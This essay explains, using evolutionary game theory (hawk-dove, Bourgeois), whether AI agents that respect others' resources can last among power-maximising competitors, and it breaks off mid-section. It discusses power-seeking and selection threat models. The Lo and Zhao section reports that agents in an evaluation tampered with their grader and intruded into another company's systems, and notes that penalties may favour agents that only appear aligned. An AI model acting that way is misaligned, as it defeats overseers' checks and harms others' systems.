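# Can AI agents that respect others' resources persist among power-maximising competitors?

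## The question, the agents and the hawk-dove game

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, often over many steps and with little supervision. Many agents need resources to do this, such as computing power, money or accounts on other people's systems. When several agents draw on the same supply, some may keep to what they have while others take whatever they can. The question is whether the restrained agents can last alongside agents that seek as much power as possible, or whether the power-seekers eventually displace them.

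The question belongs partly to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and partly to evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists developed partly to explain why animals don't fight more. Writers have given four answers. One is that respect for ownership sustains itself, because those who attack owners lose more than they gain. Another is that whatever expands fastest ends up with nearly everything. Some writers accept that there is pressure to expand but think that agents with restrained values can keep pace when they have to. Others doubt that selection is the right model, since companies decide which AI systems to build and copy.

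### Two kinds of agent

Economists call a good non-rivalrous when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, as with a mathematical theorem. Here, an agent follows a *non-rivalrous strategy* if it pursues its goals without competing for the resources that others hold or need. The resources themselves are usually still rivalrous, since two agents cannot spend the same dollar.

The strategy has two parts, which people often merge when they debate it. *Respect for holdings* means not taking resources that another agent holds. Suppose an agent running simulations on a shared computing cluster finds a password to another team's reserved processors. If it respects holdings, it does not use the password and waits for its own allocation. *Restraint in expansion* means not acquiring unclaimed resources as fast as one could. Suppose a cloud provider offers ten thousand new processors for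 rent, first come, first served. A restrained agent rents the two hundred that its task requires, even if its budget would cover them all.

An agent can have either trait without the other. A program that rents all ten thousand processors within a second of their release steals nothing but leaves none for later arrivals. An argument that owners can deter theft therefore does not by itself apply to a rival that reaches everything unowned before they do.

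A *power-maximiser* is an agent that acquires resources whenever it expects to gain more than it loses, even if others hold them. It need not be malicious or reckless. It will buy its processors if stealing them would probably get it shut down, so in a well-policed setting it may behave exactly like an agent that respects others' holdings. Their behaviour differs when a power-maximiser stands to lose little by taking what others hold.

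### Why agents might seek power

The usual reason for expecting power-maximisers is *instrumental convergence*. In its best-known form, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), this is the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. For example, a program for designing drugs and a program for playing chess would both do better with more computing power.

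Philosophers disagree about how much this predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation combines: that certain means would help with many goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue those means. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The second claim therefore needs its own argument, and he finds the leading ones too weak to show that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

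Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim. He represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by a randomly generated utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and counts a means as convergent, roughly, if an agent with such goals would more likely than not pursue it. He finds that power, in some form, passes this test. But he also proves that many options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals, which limits what we can predict. Predictions are firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also supposes randomly selected desires and finds biases toward leaving less to chance and toward preserving one's present desires. On Tarsney's reading, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals.

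Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents would choose, whereas selection determines which agents remain and can work on agents that make no plans about power. For example, a program might have a default setting that requests slightly more memory than it needs. If the extra memory makes it faster, and users copy fast programs, the setting spreads without any agent reasoning about it. Conversely, an agent may correctly conclude that stolen processors would serve its goal, take them, and lose everything when its operator notices. Doubts about instrumental convergence therefore bear mainly on how many power-maximisers there will be at the outset, and even a few would be enough for the trait to spread if selection strongly favours it.

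### What selection means for software

Selection requires variants, a way to pass on their differences, and a tendency for some variants to gain more than others. Software can meet all three conditions. Suppose a hundred firms each run a purchasing agent, and the agents differ in how aggressively they bid for scarce supplies. A firm whose agent does well may start more copies of it. A developer may train the next version on records of the most profitable deals. A firm whose agent does poorly may copy a competitor's settings. Each of these practices makes a bidding style that brings in more money or users more common, even if nobody intends to spread it.

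The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that the "evolution" in evolutionary game theory can be cultural, meaning a change in beliefs and norms over time, so nothing here depends on genes. Whether AI development counts as natural selection is a separate dispute. The theory does require a payoff, which is some quantity that governs how fast a strategy spreads. In biology, the payoff is the expected number of offspring; for software, it could be revenue, computing power or users.

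### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The theory's central concept came from a puzzle about animals. In many snake species, males wrestle for mates without using their fangs. Biologists had usually explained such restraint by its benefit to the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) aimed to show that it could benefit the individual. They simulated two thousand contests for every pairing of five fighting strategies, awarding 60 points for a win and deducting 100 for a serious injury, with smaller adjustments for scratches and time saved.

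Their Hawk always fought dangerously. It averaged 80 points against Mouse, a strategy that flees from any dangerous attack, but lost 19.5 on average against another Hawk. Mouse averaged 19.5 points against Hawk and 29 against another Mouse. Each strategy therefore did better than the other when it was rare. Maynard Smith and Price expected the population to end up mostly with Retaliators, which start no dangerous fight but usually answer one in kind, or with a variant that also occasionally probes for weakness.

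A strategy is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, if no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. To *invade* is to earn more than the prevailing strategy while rare, and so to spread. Write E(S, T) for the payoff of strategy S against an opponent using T. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

- against S, the newcomer T earns less than S does: E(S, S) > E(T, S); or
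- against S the two earn the same, E(S, S) = E(T, S), but against T it is S that earns more: E(S, T) > E(T, T).

A newcomer using T in a population of S-users meets S almost every time, so its early success depends on how well T does against S compared with how well S does against itself. If T does worse, it dies out. If T does equally well, its numbers may rise by chance until T-users start to meet one another. To stop T from spreading then, S must do better against T than T does against itself.

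Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, note that a strategy can be shown to be an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives. A claim that respectful agents are stable therefore covers only the rivals considered. The standard conditions also assume an infinite population, complete mixing, asexual inheritance, and symmetric contests between two parties at a time, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2014) explain in *A belief-based evolutionarily stable strategy*. Software that people copy whole fits the inheritance assumption rather well, but the assumption of a vast, well-mixed population is less realistic if a few companies run most of the agents.

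### The hawk-dove game

The simplest model of a fight over resources has two strategies. *Hawk* always fights for the resource, and *Dove* never does. The resource is worth V, and the loser of a fight loses C. When two Hawks meet, they fight, and each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole resource. Two Doves share it.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
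|---|---|---|
| **Hawk earns** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove earns** | 0 | V/2 |

A population of only Doves is never stable. Each Dove gets V/2, while a single Hawk among them gets V, because Doves never fight back and it meets no other Hawk, so it never loses C. This holds for any positive V, however large C is.

Whether an all-Hawk population is stable depends on how the cost of fighting, C, compares with the value of the resource, V. In such a population, each Hawk earns (V − C)/2 and a lone Dove earns nothing. If V exceeds C, the Hawks' payoff is positive and Doves cannot invade. Every agent then earns less than the V/2 it would earn in a population of Doves, but none can gain by changing alone. If C exceeds V, the Hawks' payoff is negative, so a lone Dove does better than the Hawks around it and Doves spread.

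So when C exceeds V, each strategy can invade the other, and the population settles at a mixture. To find it, let p be the fraction of Hawks. The two strategies must earn the same:

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the right-hand side from both sides leaves (V − pC)/2 = 0, and therefore

p = V/C.

If the fraction of Hawks is below V/C, fighting does better than yielding and the fraction rises. If it is above V/C, Hawks injure one another too often and the fraction falls. The mixture is also an ESS. Any alternative that plays Hawk with some other probability q does exactly as well against the mixture as the mixture does against itself, so stability depends on the second ESS condition. The mixture meets it because its payoff against the alternative exceeds the alternative's payoff against itself by C(V/C − q)²/2, which is positive for every q other than V/C.

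Carr (2025), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, uses the values V = 2 and C = 10. A Hawk then gets −4 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk and 1 against a Dove. The stable fraction of Hawks is 2/10, or 20%. At that point a Hawk earns 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, and a Dove earns 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. (Carr adds a base fitness of 4 to both, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Everyone would earn 1 in a population of Doves alone, so the arrival of Hawks eventually leaves everyone, including the Hawks, with less.

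The 20% figure can mean two things. Maynard Smith and Parker note that a mixed strategy can exist as a population of identical individuals that each vary their behaviour, or as a population of different types with fixed behaviour. If the types are fixed, four-fifths of the agents are always peaceful and the rest are always aggressive. If all agents are identical, each one attacks in a fifth of its contests, so no consistently peaceful agent has survived.

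Hawk and Dove are also imperfect stand-ins for the two kinds of agent. A power-maximiser, unlike Hawk, weighs what it could gain against what it could lose, so it would fight in a population of Doves but yield when more than V/C of its opponents are Hawks. Dove gives up even what it already has, whereas an agent that respects others' holdings may well defend its own. The basic game cannot express that difference because neither contestant owns the resource. The *Bourgeois* strategy, which fights as owner and yields as intruder, adds it. The game also leaves out restraint in expansion, because every resource in it already has two claimants.

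### Share and holdings

The ESS conditions say whether a population would resist newcomers, but not how it moves from one state to another. For that, theorists most often use the *replicator dynamics*, an equation under which a strategy becomes more common in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For two strategies, as in *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017), the rate depends on the gap between their payoffs. In the hawk-dove game the Hawk fraction changes at the rate

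dp/dt = p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2.

With V = 2 and C = 10, the last factor is 1 − 5p, so the fraction of Hawks rises when it is below 20% and falls when it is above 20%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equation can be derived from imitation as well as reproduction, using a rule in which each player compares its latest payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and, if the other did better, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Firms that borrow settings from more profitable competitors would behave roughly like this. However, the equation never introduces a strategy that is absent, so a population of only Doves stays as it is until a Hawk arrives from outside.

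The replicator dynamics track *share*, an agent's or a strategy's fraction of the total, rather than *holdings*, the absolute amount. The derivation in *The nest site lottery* (2013) starts with absolute numbers, where each strategy grows at its own rate M, and converts them to fractions of the total. A strategy's share q then changes at the rate q(M − M̄), where M̄ is the average growth rate. If every strategy grows five percentage points faster, M and M̄ rise by the same amount and the equation stays the same, so it doesn't show whether the total is growing or shrinking.

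Some models track both the fraction of Hawks and the size of the population. *Background fitness, eco-evolutionary feedbacks and the Hawk-Dove game* (2013) has an equation for each. As the population approaches the limit its environment can support, the reproductive gain from winning shrinks toward zero while fighting continues to cause deaths, so the fraction of Hawks falls. The advantage of aggression can therefore depend on how much room the population has left to grow, which an equation for the fraction of Hawks alone leaves out.

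Restrained agents can gain resources while their share of the total shrinks. Suppose that restrained agents and power-maximisers each start with 100 units of computing power, and that the restrained agents' stock grows by 2% a year and the power-maximisers' by 10%, with no theft on either side. After ten years the restrained agents hold about 122 units and their rivals about 259. The restrained agents' share has dropped from 50% to 32%, and it will keep falling toward zero even as their stock grows. An agent with a fixed task may need no more than its original 100 units, but one that must be able to fight off its rivals is in a worse position, because its safety depends on its strength relative to theirs.

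## The case that respect for ownership is stable

Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, added a strategy called Bourgeois to the hawk-dove game. A Bourgeois player plays Hawk when it owns the resource and Dove when it is the intruder. If the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the resource, neither Hawks nor Doves can spread in a population of Bourgeois players, even without an outside authority to punish anyone. This is the main theoretical reason to think that respectful agents could last among power-maximisers.

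### Adding ownership to the game

Each contest now has one owner and one intruder. Maynard Smith assumes that both know for certain which role they occupy, and that ownership changes neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning a fight. Suppose also that every player is the owner in half of its contests. Its payoff against a Bourgeois opponent is then the average of what it gets in the two roles:

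- A Bourgeois player gets V as owner, because its opponent yields, and nothing as intruder, because it yields itself. It averages V/2.
- A Hawk gets V as owner. As intruder it meets an owner that fights back, which is worth (V − C)/2. It averages V/2 + (V − C)/4, or (3V − C)/4.
- A Dove gets V/2 as owner, because it shares with an intruder that doesn't fight either, and nothing as intruder. It averages V/4.

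The same method gives the payoffs of a Bourgeois player against Hawks and Doves. The full table, which matches one that the University of Maryland uses for teaching, is:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk earns** | (V − C)/2 | V | (3V − C)/4 |
| **Dove earns** | 0 | V/2 | V/4 |
| **Bourgeois earns** | (V − C)/4 | 3V/4 | V/2 |

Doves cannot invade a Bourgeois population, since V/4 is less than V/2. Hawks cannot invade if V/2 is greater than (3V − C)/4, which simplifies to C > V. If C equals V, Hawk and Bourgeois earn the same against Bourgeois and the same against Hawk, so neither ESS condition holds. Bourgeois is therefore an ESS exactly when C exceeds V.

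Respect for ownership remains stable if newcomers can use other strategies that take account of who owns what. An owner facing a Bourgeois intruder gets V by fighting and only V/2 by not fighting. An intruder facing a Bourgeois owner averages (V − C)/2 by fighting, which is negative when C exceeds V, and gets zero by yielding. Playing Bourgeois is therefore the best reply in both roles, and any other rule, including a random one, earns less. A power-maximiser that made this calculation would leave owners alone, at least while they were as strong as it was, but it could remain in the population.

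In the example with V = 2 and C = 10, a Bourgeois player in a Bourgeois population earns 1, while a lone Hawk there earns −1 and a lone Dove 0.5. Bourgeois players earn as much as Doves do among themselves, but Hawks cannot invade a Bourgeois population because each player defends what it holds.

Bourgeois players can even do better than Doves. In a teaching example from the College of the Holy Cross, two Bourgeois players average 25 points per contest, compared with 15 for two Doves. The Doves lose points by displaying at each other before one gives up, while the Bourgeois players know at once which of them will yield.

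### How Bourgeois gets a foothold

A strategy that is stable once common may still be unable to become common. Bourgeois can become common from the mixture the example settles at, 20% Hawks and 80% Doves, where everyone averages 0.8. A single Bourgeois newcomer averages −2 against a Hawk and 1.5 against a Dove, so it also earns 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.8. Hawks and Doves ignore ownership, so against them the newcomer is in effect choosing at random between fighting and yielding, and in this mixture both choices earn the same on average.

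The tie ends once Bourgeois players start to meet one another. Suppose chance raises them to 10% of the population, and the rest are still one-fifth Hawks and four-fifths Doves. A Bourgeois player then earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, while a Dove earns 0.77 and a Hawk 0.62. The Bourgeois advantage grows as the strategy becomes more common. This is why Maynard Smith and Parker conclude that the mixture stops being an ESS once players can tell owners from intruders.

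Two players that each tossed a coin to decide whether to fight would both fight in a quarter of their contests, at an average cost to each of C/2 per fight. Two Bourgeois players never both fight, because only one of them is the owner, so each saves C/8 per contest. Bourgeois therefore earns more than the midpoint of the Hawk and Dove payoffs by C/8 times its own share of the population. Under the replicator dynamics, this advantage is enough to take it from a small share to nearly the whole population whenever C exceeds V.

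### Why ownership can settle a contest

Ownership can decide a contest even when the owner is no stronger than the intruder and wants the resource no more. Maynard Smith and Parker call a difference between contestants an *uncorrelated asymmetry* if it affects neither their fighting ability nor what they stand to gain. They doubt that any real difference fits this definition exactly. But if a difference with no such effects can settle contests, real owners' advantages don't have to be large to explain why intruders retreat.

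Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When C exceeds V, it is better to yield to an opponent that will fight and to fight an opponent that will yield. Both sides therefore benefit from any signal that indicates which one will fight. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) points out that a rule under which the player facing the sun yields would work equally well. *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (Maynard Smith, 1989) compares the effect to animals tossing a coin to decide the winner.

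Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Gilbert that fits this account. Males of a Californian swallowtail butterfly occupy hilltops, where females come to mate. A male that arrives at an occupied hilltop retreats when the occupant challenges it. Gilbert let two males use the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark in between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long and damaging fight, apparently because each had learned to treat the hilltop as its own.

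Kummer ran the other experiment on hamadryas baboons, whose males keep lasting possession of particular females. He left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes and then let in a second male that had been watching. The second male avoided conflict. When Kummer repeated the procedure with another female and reversed the males' roles, the male that had deferred before kept the female. A fixed difference in strength cannot explain both outcomes. Maynard Smith and Parker concede that the male already with the female may have valued her slightly more because he had spent effort winning her over.

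The mathematics shows that ownership alone could be enough to settle a contest, but later fieldwork has not established how often it is. According to Kokko and colleagues, researchers who look closely usually find that owners are stronger than intruders or have more to lose. Kokko and colleagues also reviewed the experiments and judged them inconclusive, because many could not separate an animal's willingness to fight from the outcome of the contest.

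### The mirror-image convention

If any signal can settle the contest, nothing in the basic game favours the owner. An *Anti-Bourgeois* player yields as owner and fights as intruder. When two such players meet, the intruder takes the resource without a fight, and each player averages V/2. A Hawk among them takes the resource unopposed as intruder but has to fight for it as owner, so it averages (3V − C)/4. A Dove averages V/4. These payoffs are the same as in a Bourgeois population with the roles exchanged, so Anti-Bourgeois is also an ESS exactly when C exceeds V.

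Neither the Bourgeois nor the anti-Bourgeois convention can invade the other. With V = 2 and C = 10, a lone anti-Bourgeois player among Bourgeois players fights whenever it is the intruder, for an average payoff of −4, and shares whenever it is the owner, for a payoff of 1. Overall it averages −1.5, as does a lone Bourgeois player among anti-Bourgeois players. Both conventions also earn 0.8 when they first appear in the mixture of Hawks and Doves, so chance would decide which one takes over.

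By this reasoning, a population of software agents that surrender their processors to any agent that demands them would be as stable as one in which each agent keeps its own. This is a serious gap in the argument, because the case for respectful agents depends on a convention that protects holders, and the theory predicts only that there will be some convention that avoids fights.

The mirror-image convention, in which owners give way to intruders, is very rare in nature. The University of Helsinki's lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) cite one example from Maynard Smith, a social spider that lives in groups where each individual has its own web. Biologists have therefore looked for a factor missing from the basic game that could explain why the convention is so rare.

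*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* lists a difference in the resource's value to owner and intruder among the asymmetries that a modeller can add to the game to explain why anti-Bourgeois is so rare. Maynard Smith and Parker studied this difference in a waiting contest, which the more persistent side wins. They found that if owners have more to gain, a convention favouring owners can invade a population that ignores ownership, but one favouring intruders cannot.

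The hawk-dove example gives the same result. Suppose the resource is worth 2.2 to its owner and 1.8 to an intruder, with C still 10. The average value is 2, so the population again settles at 20% Hawks, and everyone earns 0.8. A rare Bourgeois player earns 0.85, because it fights only when it is the owner, and the resource is worth more to owners. A rare anti-Bourgeois player earns 0.75 and dies out.

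A similar difference could easily arise between software agents. An agent that has loaded its data onto a set of processors and is halfway through a computation loses that work if another agent evicts it, while the newcomer could start elsewhere. But a difference in value influences only which convention becomes established. If anti-Bourgeois were already universal, an owner that began to resist would meet intruders that fight, and resisting would leave it worse off as long as C exceeded the resource's value to it.

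### Repeated meetings

The most common explanation for why anti-Bourgeois is rare is *infinite regress*. If two anti-Bourgeois players keep meeting, the intruder who takes the resource becomes its owner and has to give it back at the next meeting. The resource keeps changing hands, and neither player holds it long enough to make good use of it. Kokko and colleagues trace the idea to Maynard Smith's 1982 work, and it remained a verbal argument for decades.

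Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014), in *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, tested whether respect for ownership is stable using a hawk-dove model in which two players that have met will meet again with a fixed probability w. The expected number of meetings is 1/(1 − w), so at w = 0.9 a pair meets ten times on average. Taking over a resource and giving one up both reduce a player's payoff. Two anti-Bourgeois players incur these losses at every meeting because the resource changes hands, whereas two Bourgeois players avoid them by leaving the resource with its owner.

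Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt found that Bourgeois can become the only stable convention when w is above certain thresholds, which depend on the losses from taking and giving up ownership. Otherwise, anti-Bourgeois can survive despite its inefficiency. If fighting does little harm, repetition can even make anti-Bourgeois stable where a single meeting would leave only Hawk stable. A plausible reason is that an owner who gives way to an anti-Bourgeois intruder expects to get the resource back at the next meeting, and so loses less by yielding than it would in a single encounter. They conclude that infinite regress can help respect for ownership to evolve but is "no panacea".

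Kokko and colleagues instead treated V and C as consequences of how the whole population behaves, and divided the population into territory owners, who breed, and floaters, who have no territory. Owners breed only until another animal displaces them, so the model includes the full disadvantage of constantly exchanging territories. Even so, anti-Bourgeois remained stable wherever complete respect for owners was stable.

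Starting conditions mattered more. If everyone fought at first, evolution most likely led to complete respect or to partial respect, where owners always defend their territories and floaters sometimes challenge them. Complete respect was stable when fighting was dangerous and owners often died of other causes, because floaters could then expect a territory to become vacant if they waited.

Owners are therefore expected to prevail more because of where a population starts and what owners have at stake than because the alternative is inefficient. This is less troubling for AI agents than for animals, because designers can start AI agents with a convention that favours holders. The hawk-dove result implies that the convention can then sustain itself if the result's conditions hold.

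### What must hold for AI agents

The model requires a cue that lets both contestants tell accurately which of them is the owner. The cue doesn't have to predict who would win a fight, as Maynard Smith and Parker stress. When two Bourgeois players both believe they are the owner, they fight as hard as two Hawks, as the butterflies did. If V = 2, C = 10 and the intruder mistakes itself for the owner in one contest in ten, the average payoff in a Bourgeois population falls from 1 to 0.5. A Hawk in that population would average −1.3, but a Dove would average 0.45, and Doves could invade if mistakes were slightly more frequent.

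*The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* reports that Bourgeois, the strategy of respecting ownership, can be stable under a wider range of conditions when intruders sometimes believe themselves to be owners. This confusion did not fully explain why anti-Bourgeois, in which owners yield to intruders, is so rare.

Software agents could have clear cues of ownership, such as a scheduler's record of which agent reserved which processors, but they could still disagree about what the record means. One agent may treat reserved processors as taken even when they are idle, while another treats any idle processor as free. Both could sincerely claim to respect ownership and still fight over the same processors.

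Strategies must also spread according to how well they do across the whole population. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* models agents that instead copy the partner they have just met if that partner earned more. A Dove that meets a Hawk earns less and becomes a Hawk, while two Hawks that meet do equally badly, so neither switches. The only stable outcome is a population of Hawks, however damaging fights are.

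Bourgeois would fail under the same rule. In a contest between the two, a Hawk averages −1 and a Bourgeois player −2, so the Bourgeois player would copy the Hawk, even though Bourgeois players earn more against each other than Hawks do. A firm that copies whichever rival agent just beat its own would spread aggression. A firm that compared agents by their total returns over many contests would also count the aggressive agents' losses to opponents that fight back.

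Finally, the loser of a fight must on average lose more than the resource is worth. For software this is far from certain, since a failed attempt to log in to another team's machines may do the intruder almost no harm. If the resource is worth V = 2 and the loser loses only C = 1, a Hawk in a Bourgeois population earns (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25 while the Bourgeois players earn 1, so Hawks spread and respect for ownership breaks down.

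*The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) argues that respect for ownership can itself undermine this condition. Where everyone respects owners, a winner keeps its territory for a long time, which raises V. If animals can breed only on a territory and vacant ones are rare, an animal without one has little future to lose. Its cost of fighting is then close to zero, so it should attack even if it will probably lose. Grafen called this the desperado effect. The model omits it by assuming that every player is sometimes an owner, whereas lasting ownership can make some players permanent intruders.

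By this argument, the Bourgeois strategy works best for resources that are short-lived and soon replaced. Grafen's example is the speckled wood butterfly, whose males occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The patches soon disappear and new ones form, so a male without a patch loses little by waiting. Computing time that a provider rents out by the hour is similar. Permanent control of a scarce data centre is more like a long-term territory, and an agent that needs the data centre to keep operating would have little reason to respect the holder's ownership.

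### Resources that nobody holds yet

Even with Bourgeois added, the game still doesn't model restraint in expansion. Bourgeois specifies what to do as owner and as intruder, but not how hard to try to become the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker set aside any competition to arrive first by assuming that the traits that make an animal an owner, such as early maturity, are inherited independently of how it behaves in a contest.

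Agents that respect each other's holdings can still compete intensely for unowned resources, because in a Bourgeois population the owner gets the resource's value, V, and the intruder gets nothing. With V = 2, an agent that is the owner in half of its contests earns an average of 1 per contest. A faster agent that reaches the resource first in 60% of its contests earns 1.2 without ever attacking an owner. The convention makes theft unprofitable, but it rewards the agents that claim unowned resources fastest and does not protect those that limit their own expansion.

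## The case that selection favours expansion

A convention that protects owners does not help an agent that is slow to acquire resources. Writers who expect expanding agents to win rely on this weakness, and some also expect selection to reward agents that take others' resources. Hendrycks (2023) makes the broadest case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to build unselfish ones.

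### From competition to selfish agents

Hendrycks's two main premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, a developer who builds an altruistic agent cannot prevent selfish agents from prevailing, because other developers will build less altruistic agents that outcompete it.

He begins the case for the first premise by arguing that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection. He expects agents to vary because armies, companies and individuals want them for different purposes. Traits can carry over even when developers train a model from scratch, because they usually reuse earlier architectures and data. He also argues that some systems will spread more than others. For example, an AI system so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be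 disruptive is more likely to survive and spread than one that is easy to switch off.

These conditions make some selection likely, but it may not outweigh deliberate design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), for instance, models AI systems that design their successors while humans control the fitness function, which determines how well each program reproduces.

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken that control, as companies and governments delegate decisions to AI because it is cheaper and more efficient than human labour. He predicts that people will check its work carefully at first but stop after months without having to correct it, and that organisations that keep checking will lose to those that don't. Selection could then act very quickly, since many generations of software might pass in minutes.

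Hendrycks's historical evidence starts with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself. It was stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were harder to explain. Large language models then had abilities that their developers had not anticipated. Hendrycks concludes that developers gave up some control at each step in exchange for performance. This is reasonable evidence that competition can make AI systems less transparent, but weaker evidence that it makes them selfish, since AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but does not take anything from others.

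The case for the second premise depends on how Hendrycks defines "selfish". He uses the word for behaviour that helps an agent propagate its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. He imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it will do better than the first whenever it can gain by breaking the law unnoticed.

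When it comes to resources, the second agent is an *opportunist* that respects others' holdings except where the holder cannot defend them. It would leave a well-guarded server alone and use an unguarded one. It has an advantage if theft is hard to detect. However, extra options can be a handicap when others know about them. A supplier might give account access to an agent that reliably obeys the law and refuse it to one that obeys only when watched.

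Hendrycks also draws on Maynard Smith's point that evolution tends to produce agents that exploit generosity, so universal altruism is not evolutionarily stable. A population of Doves is unstable for this reason, but a population of Bourgeois players is stable when the harm from fighting exceeds the value of the resource. The instability of altruism therefore doesn't show that agents that respect others' holdings will disappear.

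His definition of selfishness also covers expansion without theft. He writes that an AI system often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves a person without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also applies the term to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. An agent could do both, and become far more influential than its competitors, without breaking into anyone's servers. Even if selection favours selfishness in this sense, it might favour agents that expand quickly rather than agents that steal.

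### Whether cooperation could evolve instead

An obvious objection is that evolution has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats feed group members that have failed to find blood, and people often help strangers at a cost to themselves. Hendrycks considers the main explanations for such behaviour and argues that none of them gives AI systems much reason to cooperate with humans:

- **Reciprocity:** Helping others pays if they are likely to return the favour, either directly or because of the helper's reputation. Once AI systems are far more capable than people, people will have little to offer them. Hendrycks points out that humans rarely cooperate with ravens.
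- **Kin selection:** A gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives that also carry it. AI systems are much more similar to one another than to us, so this mechanism would favour other AI systems.
- **Group selection:** Groups whose members cooperate may outcompete other groups. But a group of AI systems has no reason to include humans unless they contribute something, and cooperation within groups often goes with hostility between them, as in chimpanzees.
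- **Moral reasoning:** More intelligent agents might discover moral truths and act on them. For this to protect us, there would have to be such truths, they would have to be good for humans, and AI systems would have to follow them. Hendrycks thinks it would be folly to rely on all three.

He is more hopeful about incentives, built-in consciences and institutions, though he finds flaws in each.

These replies are mostly about how AI systems would treat humans. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could emerge within a community of AI systems, and he expects kinship and group membership to make them favour one another. His argument is therefore quite compatible with AI agents respecting each other's holdings. But his points about groups suggest that this respect might not extend to outsiders, since agents that work for one company could cooperate closely and still raid another company's servers.

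*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines the point about reciprocity with a mathematical model of competing AI lineages, each made up of many running copies, or instances, of a system. An aligned instance uses some of its resources to help humans, while a self-directed instance uses everything to replicate itself. If the help simply makes humanity better off, every lineage benefits, but only the helpful one gives up resources it could have used to replicate, so selection works against helping.

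Helping can survive in their model because instances in the same lineage may share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and infrastructure, so they may all fail at once. Suppose a fault disables most instances in two lineages, and people choose to restore the lineage that has helped them. Helping then slows a lineage's growth in normal times but speeds up its recovery. Selection can favour a lineage that mixes aligned and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either behaviour alone.

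The insurance fails if people cannot tell which instances have helped them, or if AI systems can restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find a threshold for each when restoration is all that people provide. Selection favours no helping at all if people identify helpful instances too inaccurately, or if AI systems are good enough at restoring themselves, however accurately people identify helpful instances.

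Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to become harder to meet. A growing AI population spreads humans' limited capacity for restoration over more instances. Evaluating AI systems also takes effort but benefits everyone, so people have an incentive to leave the work to others. The model thus supports Hendrycks's view that reciprocity with humans lasts only while humans have something to offer, but it also shows that selection need not favour purely self-directed AI in the meantime.

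Lo and Zhao find that, if evaluation is imperfect, severe penalties for self-directed behaviour can favour agents that merely appear aligned or that evade control. They cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident shows that current agents do not always respect others' resources. Whether selection favours such agents depends on whether developers copy them or correct them.

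### The race for unclaimed territory

Expansion can win even if nobody steals. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) shows this with an economic model of space colonisation. Colonists send out small craft called seeds, which land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. He writes that enforcement would be especially difficult when seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

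In Hanson's model, a seed that arrives at an occupied oasis fails, and no one takes over an established colony. The colonists in effect completely respect each other's holdings and compete only for unoccupied oases, so the model is a direct test of restraint in expansion.

Suppose each colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey. While empty oases are plentiful, each colony then founds on average

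G = N/A

new ones. If seeds travel a distance x and each generation takes a time T, the frontier moves at speed x/T. Hanson shows that at a stable frontier, colonists use whatever strategy makes x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more.

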